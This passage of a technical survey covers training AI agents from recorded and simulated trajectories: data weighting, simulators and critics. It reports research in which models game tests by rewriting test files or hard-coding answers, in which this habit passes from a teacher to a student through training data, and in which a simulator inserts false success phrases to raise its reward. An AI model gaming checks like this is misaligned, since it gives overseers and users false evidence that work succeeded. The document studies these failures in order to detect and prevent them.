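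This shift may matter less than it seems. Yang and colleagues built four training sets of 500 successful trajectories each, with different average difficulties. From the easiest set to the hardest, the trained models solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the benchmark, with no trend. Performance on hard tasks could still fall without showing in the overall score, but there is little reason to devote many resources to collecting trajectories only because they are harder.

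Trajectories from a single teacher also reflect a single way of working. Pipelines can add variety by using several teachers, as *SWE-Next* (2026) did with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Task wording affects variety too. When Yang and colleagues described every bug with a fixed template, the teacher's trajectories contained 31% fewer distinct actions than when a language model wrote each description.

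Even a varied set of successes may not show how to recover from being stuck. More than 25% of the trained coding model's attempts contained the same command at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4% of Claude's. Of the attempts with such a run, 89% failed. The trained model probably gets stuck more often because Claude's successes contain few examples of getting out of such a loop, since Claude seldom gets into one.

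### Learning how much each trajectory should count

A filter keeps or drops a trajectory. Verma and colleagues instead learn a weight for each one, by testing which weights lead to a policy that does well on real data. The method is called bilevel optimisation because one training problem sits inside another:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{\tau} w_\phi(\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau).$$

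The inner level trains the policy $\theta$ on real and generated trajectories together, with each trajectory's loss $\mathcal{L}$ weighted by $w_\phi(\tau)$. A small network with parameters $\phi$ computes this weight from the trajectory. The outer level adjusts $\phi$ to lower the resulting policy's loss on held-out real trajectories.

Solving the inner problem again after every change in the weights would take far too long. The method therefore uses two copies of the policy, one trained only on the weighted mixture and the other on both the mixture and the held-out data. A trajectory's weight rises if the second copy fits it better than the first does, relative to other trajectories in the batch. A better fit suggests that the trajectory is consistent with the held-out data.

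In these experiments, the trained model itself generated the synthetic data. It continued real trajectories from their second step, writing both the agent's actions and the environment's replies. The weighting method would work the same way on a teacher's trajectories, but the size of the gain might differ.

The researchers tested the method on an online shopping task, a negotiation over the price of a car, and a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average reward when real data was scarce, for a policy that uses simple estimates of future reward. Higher is better, and the three tasks have different scales.

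| Training data | Shopping (Llama 3 8B) | Car negotiation (GPT-2) | Guessing game (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal weights | 0.24 | 26.7 | 1.01 |
| Real and generated, equal weights | 0.23 | 31.1 | 1.01 |
| Real, learned weights | 0.32 | 36.3 | 2.90 |
| Real and generated, learned weights | 0.40 | 40.9 | 3.46 |

Compared with weighting all the data equally, learned weights raised the reward by about three quarters on the shopping task and by about a third in the negotiation, and more than tripled it in the guessing game. Part of that gain came from the held-out data, which covered the same categories of task as the final test and which only the methods with learned weights could use. The methods in the last two rows both used it, so the difference between them is a fairer measure of what the generated data added. That difference is positive in all eight comparisons with scarce data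 but in only three of six with plentiful data.

Adding generated data with equal weights lowered the reward in eight of the 14 comparisons across both amounts of data. Simple filters did not reliably fix this. In the car negotiation, the reward fell from 31.1 to 20.1 when the researchers kept only the generated conversations that the generator itself rated as successful, and to 19.9 when Claude Opus 4.8 helped set the weights. In the guessing game, however, keeping only the conversations that the generator rated as successful raised the reward from 1.01 to 2.18.

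Learned weights were biased toward generated trajectories that resembled the real data, with correlations between weight and distance from that data of −0.10 to −0.49. Unusual trajectories are often bad, but they can also fill gaps in the data. A coding team using this method would need to include successful trajectories on hard tasks in its held-out set and check that set for trajectories in which the agent deleted tests, because the held-out data determines which trajectories the method favours.

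### Gaming inherited from the teacher

A strong teacher can pass a check without doing the task, and a model that trains on its trajectories may learn to do the same. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment to measure this. The model must combine a few numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and an empty space for the expression, and another holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, making the target easier, or rewriting the test to always pass.

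A separate program checks the expression against the original problem. An attempt counts as gaming if it passes the model's copy of the test but does not solve the original problem. In most coding environments nobody can measure gaming exactly, because the tests are the only check available.

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced about 16,000 trajectories. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as an ordinary pipeline would. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by gaming the test. The teacher had no instruction to cheat, but occasionally did so when it could not find a solution.

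The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then trained them further with online reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the editable test. They ran the same online training on eight models without the fine-tuning. Six of those eight did not learn to game the test and got better at the real task. The fine-tuning changed that for some of the six:

| Model | Gaming after fine-tuning and online training |
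|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Over 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near zero |

The gaming rate was close to zero in all of them after fine-tuning and before any online training, so a team that tested its model then would have seen nothing wrong. The later rise also needed a reward that could be gamed, so a team that trains only offline, or whose later reward is sound, faces a smaller risk than the 96% suggests.

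A model that doesn't learn gaming when 1.2% of its training trajectories contain it may still learn it when the share is higher. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 trajectories, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained gaming. Llama 3.2 3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% at all three levels. Qwen2.5-3B's rate was about 19% at the 5% level and around 50% at 10% and 20%. Every set was the same size, so the larger share of gaming trajectories must explain Qwen2.5-3B's increase.

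The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and hid the rest. They used a language model to flag solutions that simply returned the answers the visible tests expected. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after online training for Qwen3-8B. The models had learned to rewrite a test file but hard-coded answers here, so a general readiness to pass tests by any means seems to have carried over. The flags showed only moderate to substantial agreement with human labels, so the exact rates are less certain than those in the number game.

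Gaming by a teacher, like a judge's errors, does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a teacher games the check in 2% of the attempts that it can't complete honestly. At the coding pipeline's success rates, gamed trajectories would make up 1.4% of accepted trajectories on easy tasks and 8.9% on hard ones. A pipeline that keeps sampling until every task has a success will collect gamed trajectories from the tasks that the teacher can never solve. Limiting the number of trajectories per task increases their share of the data, because the limit removes honest successes on easy tasks first.

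### Clean answers with suspect reasoning

Removing every trajectory that games the check may not remove every trace of gaming from the training data. Researchers tested this in 2025 with GPT-4o mini on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the incorrect one, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining special cases with a judge and by hand, leaving a training set of 146 examples, all with honest answers.

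Before training on these examples, the researchers removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, so each example contained only an ordinary request, some reasoning and an honest solution. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model still wrote special cases to pass the tests more often than it had before training. Training on similar honest answers with the instruction left in place lowered the rate, as one would expect.

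The researchers described the effect as nearly as large as that of training on dishonest answers alone. That comparison overstates the effect's relative size, because the dishonest answers kept the instruction in their prompts, which would teach the model to cheat mainly when told to. The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. The same data increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more gaming than leaving it in.

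Readers of the work replied that the examples were less clean than their answers. The researchers then analysed the reasoning and found that half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get round the incorrect expectations, then wrote the correct code. The labels described the answers correctly, but training also reinforced this reasoning. Training on the answers alone would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this was worth testing.

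The same mismatch can occur in ordinary pipelines, because teams often give the teacher instructions that they delete before training. *From Procedures to Permissions* gives its teacher a step-by-step procedure for each task, then removes it so that the trained agent has to work out the steps itself. That procedure is harmless, but if a team tells its teacher that passing the tests is all that matters, the teacher's trajectories will still reflect that instruction after the team deletes it.

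Reasoning that mentions tests is visible in the data, but research published in 2025 found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. This effect is called subliminal learning. In one example, a model that had been made to like owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. The effect generally appeared only when the two models shared a base model. The data probably carries small statistical patterns that only a model with nearly the same weights picks up.

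The effect in the experiment with honest answers can't be entirely subliminal, since the data also affected models other than GPT-4o mini. But the effect was strongest on GPT-4o mini, so part of it may be subliminal. Training Qwen on Claude's trajectories should be fairly safe from subliminal transfer, but the risk remains when a model trains on its own earlier attempts, as in iterated offline training or when Qwen trains on the part of the web data that it produced.

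### What an outcome filter removes

An outcome filter can remove failures and any gaming that its check detects. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with an exact check, which had to run only once, on a fixed set of files. They deleted every gaming trajectory from the o4-mini data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same online training with the same editable test. Gaming stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems without gaming, the best result of any remedy they tried.

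In the number game, gaming always changes a protected part of a file, so the file comparison used to screen attempts before relabelling would detect every case. Coding teams rarely have such an exact check. In a real repository, an agent can also hard-code expected answers without touching a test file, so the verifier should include some tests that the teacher never saw.

A check of the final result cannot assess how the teacher reached it. *From Procedures to Permissions* gives a rough measure of how many bad trajectories such a check would miss. Its judge rejected 1,542 trajectories, of which 895 had a wrong or incomplete result. The other 647 failed only on other grounds, such as opening protected files or not really following the procedure. A filter that checked only results would have accepted these 647, and they would have made up 18% of the accepted set. A successful result also doesn't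 show whether a helper agent needed all the access it received, since an agent with access to every file can finish a task that needed only one.

The trained model can also learn the teacher's working habits, which the filter does not check. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues included a failing test in the description of each bug. The teacher solved 390 of 600 tasks instead of 328, and every accepted solution passed the verifier. But the teacher no longer needed to reproduce the bug itself, and the model trained on its trajectories also did so less often. On the 500 benchmark tasks, that model tried to reproduce the bug in 127 attempts, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary descriptions. The two models solved similar shares of the tasks, 7.3% and 7.7% respectively, so the benchmark score would not have shown the change either.

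## Generating trajectories in a simulated environment

A teacher can add trajectories only where it has a working environment to act in. Some applications have no safe test copy, and others are too slow or expensive to run thousands of times. In those cases, a simulator can generate the observations instead.

### What the simulator reads and writes

To write a plausible reply, the simulator needs information about what the environment can do and what has happened so far. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to simulate environments. Their prompt has up to five parts: the simulator's task, the available actions, the initial state, example exchanges, and instructions on how the simulation should go. The actions and observations so far follow the prompt.

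The initial state can include things the agent can't see. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave its simulator for the household game ALFWorld the contents of every closed cupboard, so that it could correctly describe what the agent finds on opening one. For the date parser, the hidden state would be the twelve tests and the code in files the agent hasn't opened. If the simulator isn't given that code, it has to generate its own and keep later outputs consistent with it.

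The simulator writes the next observation and, in some designs, decides whether the task has succeeded. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checks both the tool calls and the simulator's replies. If a call has missing or wrongly typed arguments, a program returns an error message without using the simulator. For valid calls, the program compares the reply's format with the tool's description. The simulator's own model, prompted as a judge, then looks for contradictions with earlier replies, and the simulator gets a limited number of chances to correct them. These checks catch malformed and inconsistent replies, but they can't show what a real application would have returned.

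A simulator can be a general model with a good prompt or a model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often each kind predicted the next observation exactly. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 77% of steps in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 40,000 trajectories from the same game reached 99.9% and 98.6%. On WebShop, an imitation shopping site, a similar model reached 79%, even with 70,000 trajectories. The researchers found that search results, which vary widely, were especially hard to simulate.

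### Simia: a whole trajectory in one call

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a pipeline in which one model writes both the agent's side and the environment's. Simia starts from seed trajectories (existing records of completed tasks). A language model screens the seeds and discards any that are incomplete, inconsistent or badly formatted. The pipeline then builds a prompt from one seed, the tool descriptions, the rules the agent must follow and the expected format.

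Given this prompt, GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete new trajectory, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs. The prompt requires a different scenario that needs similar problem-solving and about as many turns. Prompting the models repeatedly produced 30,000 trajectories from 76 office tasks and 90,000 from about 5,000 customer-service conversations. A program then repairs broken tool calls and discards trajectories that it can't parse or that use nonexistent tools.

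Nothing after the generation step checks whether the task succeeded. The model that plans a tool call also writes the tool's reply, so it can easily write a reply that makes the plan work. A real environment often returns something the agent did not expect, but these trajectories include unexpected results only if the model happens to write them.

The simulated data still helped on τ²-bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop. Qwen3-8B solved 23.8% of tasks before training, 35.7% after training on the seeds and 49.3% after training on the simulated trajectories. For a different model, with 7 billion parameters, training on simulated trajectories worked about as well as training on the same number of seeds in two groups of benchmarks, and better on τ²-bench. The seeds came from the same kinds of task as the benchmarks, so these results provide little evidence about performance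 in unfamiliar environments.

One of Simia's largest gains looks doubtful. Li, Inan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B rose from 3.9% to 58.8% on the tasks in OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, that use two applications. They attribute the low starting score to the model's long, repetitive reasoning. Lee and colleagues later measured the same model at 63.2% before training and 61.3% after training on Simia's data. Most of the original gain probably came from teaching the model to finish its answers. Other models improved in both studies.

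### Adding the instruction afterwards

In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a teacher agent explores simulated web pages and phone screens without a user request. GPT-4o mini serves as both the teacher and the environment, in separate calls. The teacher proposes a small goal that suits the current page, such as opening the account page, and acts until it judges the goal complete. It then proposes another, such as checking the order history, and stops when the actions form a coherent task.

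A language model summarises the actions as a user's request only after they have been taken. The teacher rewrites its reasoning to fit that request, because relabelling would otherwise leave reasoning that refers to the old goal. A filter removes trajectories in which an action targets an invalid element, an action changes nothing, or the reasoning names a different action from the one taken.

The small aims make the teacher's choices more varied. In a version of the simulator that also consulted some recorded pages, removing the small aims lowered the trained agent's success on WebArena from 6.4% to 1.7%, because the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements. The simulator writes a short overview of each page, then a detailed draft, then the structured page. Writing the page in one stage lowered success to 4.1%.

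Wang and colleagues also ran their collection method on the real test sites. The resulting agent solved 4.3% of WebArena's 812 tasks (about 35), compared with 6.3% (about 51) for an agent trained only on simulated pages. The difference is suggestive but not decisive. The researchers attribute it to searches that found nothing, pages that required a login, and too few user accounts on the real sites to show much variety. A simulator can avoid all of these problems, but a deployed agent will still meet failed searches and login pages, so the training data should include some.

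### Equal numbers of real and simulated trajectories

Li, Wang and colleagues compared training on real and simulated trajectories. They collected 1,000 successful trajectories from the real environment and 1,000 from their fine-tuned simulator, then trained separate copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The same agent, a model other than GPT-4o, collected both sets. The simulator had been trained on GPT-4o's trajectories, so using a different agent made it less likely to repeat what it had memorised.

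In SciWorld, a policy trained on the simulated trajectories performed as well as one trained on the real ones, and a policy trained on all 2,000 did better than either. The combined set was twice as large, so its advantage could come from size alone. In WebShop, the simulated set was similarly effective, and mixtures gave the most stable gains.

The simulator labeled its own trajectories as successes or failures, so some of the 1,000 had probably failed, though not enough to make the policy clearly worse.

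By default, the simulator was trained on 40,000 real trajectories in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, so the comparison does not show that a team can replace 1,000 real trajectories with simulated ones without collecting other real data. The simulator's accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 trajectories in the structured games. The invented coding log has only 4,000 attempts in a less predictable environment, so its owners would probably have to prompt a general model instead of training one, with lower accuracy.

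### Transfer to unfamiliar applications

Lee and colleagues started with only the names of twelve domains, such as finance and travel. A language model generated 65 applications with a total of 1,062 functions, and another model generated tasks for them. GLM-5.1 then acted as both teacher and simulator. For each call, the simulator received the function's description, the arguments, the task, earlier calls to the same application and their replies, the date, and the details of a virtual user.

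In one example, the teacher has to remove every item costing more than $20 from a food-delivery cart. The simulator generates a cart, deletes two items and shows the remaining three when the teacher views the cart again. The totals stay correct throughout, including a delivery fee and a tax of 8.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested the trained models on OfficeBench and AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications. Both run real code, and none of their applications appeared in the new training data. To measure how much the history matters, they repeated the process with a "stateless" simulator, which received only the function's description and the current arguments. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved.

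| Training data | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two apps | OfficeBench, three apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| Simia | 1.6% | 0.7% | 71.6% | 38.0% |
| Stateless simulator | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| Simulator with history | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |

The simulator with history produced better training data in all 28 comparisons across seven models. But data from the stateless simulator still more than doubled the AppWorld scores, so much of the benefit must come from general skills such as reading function descriptions and chaining calls. The Simia data used here covered only OfficeBench's applications, which may explain the collapse on AppWorld. With the number of trajectories fixed at 3,524, increasing the number of domains from three to twelve raised overall success from 62.5% to 67.7%.

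Invented applications are easier to simulate than real ones. The simulator's replies should still be plausible and consistent with each other, but they don't have to match an existing product. By contrast, a team that wants an agent for its own repository needs replies that are accurate about that repository.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports results for specific tools, although its agents learned by online reinforcement learning inside the simulator, not from a fixed log. On MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks using tools such as GitHub and PostgreSQL, training in a plain simulation raised an agent's score from 21.5% to 24.6%. The score reached 33.8% when the simulator also received instructions on which errors to inject, which results to withhold and what final state the task required. On another tool benchmark, training in the plain simulation lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, while the version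 with instructions raised it to 36.1%. The researchers attribute the weak results of plain simulation to a lack of information about the environment.

### Rare states and false transitions

A simulator adds the most coverage in states that an agent rarely reaches or should not enter just for practice. One prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, where a large software package downloads normally but fails to unpack. A team could ask for hundreds of such failures, each with a different cause. The team could also simulate paid services or the deletion of production records without paying for the services or losing data. These simulations could supply examples of recovery, which are scarce in a strong teacher's successful trajectories.

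Simulated trajectories can improve a dataset's coverage even when the simulator's observations are wrong. Suppose the agent calls a date library with an option that doesn't exist, and the simulator prints twelve passing tests where the real environment would return an error. The coverage ratio depends only on states and actions, so the false result improves it as much as a real one would, and a pessimistic method lowers its penalty for the action.

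Small error rates add up over long tasks. If 2% of the simulator's replies are wrong and errors are independent, the share of 20-step trajectories without any error is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A third of the trajectories therefore contain at least one false reply. At 50 steps, only 36% are free of error. Real errors are not independent, because a simulator that invents a file in one step will probably refer to it again. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more trajectories free of error but puts more errors in the rest.

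Lee and colleagues had a language model judge their simulator's replies to 26,716 calls in 1,000 successful trajectories, and it rated 96.0% of them valid. At about 27 calls per trajectory, that is roughly one invalid reply per trajectory on average. If errors were independent, only about a third of the trajectories would be free of them.

The simulator did worse on calls that read something an earlier call had changed. The judge accepted 88.7% of its replies to 469 such calls. Coding agents make these calls constantly, since every test run after an edit depends on that edit. If each run had an independent 88.7% chance of being simulated correctly, five runs would all be correct in 55% of attempts.

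Many false replies do no harm to the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this by replaying the actions from simulated attempts in the real environment. These are some of their success rates:

| Agent and environment | Acting in the real environment | According to the simulator | Simulated actions replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 58.0% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, TextWorld | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% |
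| GPT-4-turbo, SciWorld | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, WebShop | 29.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% |

In ALFWorld, the simulator was accurate enough that nearly all simulated results also held in the real environment. In TextWorld, a text adventure, every attempt by GPT-4o mini succeeded in the simulator, but 31% of them failed when replayed in the real environment. The simulator could also be too strict, as it was with Claude in SciWorld.

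The researchers link weaker agents' poor transfer to the simulator being trained only on GPT-4o trajectories. In SciWorld, they compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 from each of four agents. For GPT-4o mini, which was not among the four, the success rate on replay rose from 49% to 81% of its real success rate. Training data for a simulator should therefore include poor attempts as well as expert ones.

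### When the simulator grants success

An agent in a simulated environment can score well by producing text that leads the simulator to generate a good outcome. For example, if the agent states that its fix should work and reruns the tests, the simulator may generate a pass because that is a natural continuation of the text. To guard against this, the simulator can be shown only the agent's actions and earlier observations. Li, Wang and colleagues' simulator works this way, but Simia's fine-tuning pipeline can't, because a single model call generates both the agent's turns and the environment's responses.

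False passes also tend to end up in the training data, because an agent with broken code keeps editing and rerunning the tests until they pass, whether or not the pass is real. If the simulator wrongly reports a pass in 2% of test runs, and each failing attempt would otherwise run the tests ten times, about 18% of those attempts would end in a false success. On the hard tasks in the invented log, where 5% of attempts really succeed, 1,000 attempts would yield 50 real successes and about 174 false ones, so only 22% of the accepted trajectories would be correct.

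The risk is greater when the simulator also determines the reward. In a variant of Simia for online training, o4-mini simulates the environment and then judges whether the agent earned the reward. The prompt for office tasks includes a warning against trusting the agent's claim to have finished. But the judgment still depends on observations that o4-mini generated, so an earlier false observation can be taken as evidence of success.

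A simulator can also give more useful feedback than the real environment. In one of Li, Inan and colleagues' examples, a real calendar returned only a fixed failure message, while the simulator returned a message with the reason, which was that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then corrected the time and earned the reward. Agents trained in the simulator did slightly better on OfficeBench than agents trained in the real environment (64.7% against 60.8% on two-application tasks), although the difference is probably only two tasks. More detailed feedback may help an agent learn, but the agent won't get it from the real calendar once deployed.

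A simulator trained on a reward can itself learn to game that reward. The Qwen Team based part of their simulator's reward on a judge's scores, and it learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its replies, which raised the score without making the replies more accurate. An agent trained in such an environment would see reports of success even when its actions had failed. To counter this, the team based a tenth of the reward on executable checks and required exact matches wherever the real output was predictable.

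### Checks before training

Replaying a sample of accepted trajectories in the real environment gives an estimate of what share of the successes are false. If 20 of 100 fail, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. It also helps to record where the real observations first differ from the simulated ones, because the same kind of mistake may recur throughout the data. Some replays fail only because the simulator invented a name, such as that of a product the shop doesn't sell. Starting from real observations reduces this problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues started WebShop simulations from real search results, GPT-4o's success rate on replay rose from 56% to nearly 100% of its success rate in the real environment.

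Replay requires a disposable copy of the environment. Without one, the team can hold out some observations from the log and test how well the simulator predicts them. The team should report accuracy separately for observations that depend on an earlier change to the environment, since an overall average would hide errors on them.

Keeping the state in a program prevents some errors. A program can store files, shopping carts or account balances and update them after each action, so the simulator writes only what the program can't compute. For example, Wang and colleagues handle scrolling with fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* fills a database with 300 to 500 rows of fictional facts for its invented search tasks and computes the correct answer from those facts before the agent starts searching.

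The simulator still shaped how agents trained on those search tasks behaved. It was designed to leave details out of its search results, so the agents learned to open full pages about 4.0 times per attempt, compared with 1.5 for agents trained on a live search engine. This habit was useful on a test with real searches, where the simulator-trained agents reached an item-level F1 score of 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for the agents trained on live search. Agents trained in a less carefully designed simulator might learn harmful habits.

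Something other than the simulator should judge whether a trajectory succeeded. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge trajectories that GLM-5.1 had simulated, and people agreed with 92 of 100 acceptances and 98 of 100 rejections. But the people and the judge read the same simulated record, so neither could tell whether a real application would have replied differently. For code, a team can apply the agent's final edits to the real repository and run the twelve tests there. This needs only one real test run per trajectory and removes the false successes that those tests can detect. The remaining trajectories may still contain false simulator replies at intermediate steps, and the policy will learn to act on those replies.

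## Estimating the value of single steps with a critic

An annotator judges a recorded step by reading it, while a critic learns to estimate the step's value from what followed similar steps elsewhere in the log. The critic's estimates let a policy combine the good parts of different attempts.

### Action values, state values and advantages

A critic's estimates always refer to some policy $\pi$ that carries on with the attempt. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The state value is the average action value over the actions that $\pi$ might take there, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

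$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the agent repairing the date parser would succeed 60% of the time from its current state, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the value of that state is 0.6. If rerunning only the failing test raises the chance of success to 70%, that action has a value of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.1. On an easy task, even useless actions have high values because the agent will probably succeed anyway, but only actions that improve on the policy's usual behaviour have a positive advantage.

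### Learning values from recorded steps

The return from any step is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next state $s'$. Taking expectations gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Each recorded step supplies $r$ and $s'$, so the critic can learn by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards the temporal-difference target, $r + \gamma V(s')$. Monte Carlo training is simpler and uses the return that the attempt earned as the target. If a good diagnosis precedes a bad edit, the Monte Carlo target for the diagnosis is 0. The temporal-difference target is the value of the state after the diagnosis, and other attempts that passed through similar states contribute to that value.

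The definition of $V$ determines which policy the critic evaluates. If $V$ is an average over the recorded actions, the critic evaluates the policy that produced the log. Defining $V$ as a maximum over all possible actions would evaluate the best policy instead, but this relies on guesses about actions that were never recorded.

Implicit Q-learning is a compromise that uses only recorded actions but leans towards the better ones. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, give its two losses:

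$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[L_2^\tau(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big].$$

The second uses the expectile loss, a squared error that counts differently on each side of zero:

$$L_2^\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u > 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To see its effect, take a state where the log contains two actions equally often, with values $q_1 > q_2$. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives $\tau(q_1 - V) = (1-\tau)(V - q_2)$, and therefore

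$$V = \tau q_1 + (1-\tau)\,q_2.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the state value is the ordinary average of the action values. With $\tau = 0.9$, it lies nine tenths of the way from the worse action's value to the better one's, and it approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1.

A good action has less influence on the state's value when it is rare in the log. If it makes up 5% of the records and the other actions are worth nothing, $\tau = 0.9$ gives a state value of only 32% of the good action's value, while $\tau = 0.99$ gives 84%. But with a higher $\tau$, a single recorded action with an inflated value can determine the state's value.

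### Joining two failed attempts

Suppose the rules for the date-parser task forbid the agent from opening a file of customer records. Opening the file earns a reward of −1, a final test run in which every test passes earns +1, and everything else earns 0. An attempt succeeds only if it passes the tests without breaking the rule, which gives a total reward of 1.

The log contains two attempts of four steps each. In attempt A, the agent reads the parser's source, traces the error to one line, rewrites the whole module badly and fails the tests. In attempt B, it opens the customer records to see how people write dates, traces the error to the same line, adds the month names there and passes the tests. The undiscounted total reward is 0 for both attempts, so filtered fine-tuning would discard both.

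After the second step, both agents know the faulty line and neither has changed the code. If the critic treats these two positions as the same state, working backwards with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.9$ gives these values:

| Step | Action | Reward | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | Read the source | 0 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| 1 (B) | Open the customer records | −1 | −0.34 | −0.90 |
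| 2 (both) | Trace the error to a line | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 (A) | Rewrite the module | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 3 (B) | Add the month names | 0 | 0.90 | +0.09 |
| 4 (A) | Run the tests, which fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (B) | Run the tests, which pass | +1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that takes the action with the highest value reads the source, traces the error, adds the month names and passes the tests. No attempt in the log follows this sequence. Reading the source has a value of 0.66, even though the only agent that did so later failed, because attempt B contains a better way to continue from the same point.

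Joining two attempts at a shared state depends on two conditions that agent logs often lack. First, the log must contain a reward somewhere. If every attempt had earned only a final reward of 0, the critic would learn a value of 0 for every step. On the invented log's hard tasks with no successful attempt, about 60 in all, a critic can help only by generalising from other tasks. Second, the critic must recognise the shared state, which is harder when it reads the whole history, because the two attempts have different histories.

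### Digi-Q: choosing among actions nobody tried

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that operate an Android phone by reading screenshots and issuing commands such as a click at given coordinates. The log contained 1,296 attempts at web-shopping tasks and 1,008 at general ones, all by an existing agent, AutoUI. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it judged that the agent had completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

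The critic is built on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 often couldn't predict what a click would do, though it could answer questions about what was on a screen. Bai and colleagues first fine-tuned it to predict whether an action would change the screen substantially, which a program can label by comparing the screenshots before and after. They then froze the model and used temporal-difference targets to train only a small network on top of it, with about 1% of the parameters. Training a whole large model this way takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. They estimate the value of a state by averaging the critic's values for actions sampled from the policy, without the expectile loss.

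During policy training, a copy of the logging agent proposes 16 actions for each recorded screen. The critic scores them, and the policy learns to imitate the highest-scoring action if its advantage is positive. This procedure doesn't require executing the proposed actions, so it needs no phone. The table gives success rates on test tasks.

| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
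| AutoUI, the logging agent | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with live interaction | 74.5% | 57.3% |

DigiRL, the best earlier offline method, estimates only state values, so it can assess only the action that an agent took. Digi-Q raised success from 53.3% to 64.6%, averaged over the two groups of tasks. This is a gain of 11.3 percentage points, or 21.2% in relative terms, as Bai and colleagues report it. Each group had 96 test tasks and the researchers repeated the offline training three times, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored the test, so the policy's test score would also have risen if it had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

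The ablations, all on web shopping, show that nearly every part of the method matters:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.0% |
| Critic built on older image and text encoders | 47.6% |
| Critic trained on Monte Carlo returns | 37.5% |
| Critic without the screen-change training | 31.9% |
| Policy trained with a policy gradient | 37.5% |
| Policy trained with advantage-weighted regression | 19.4% |

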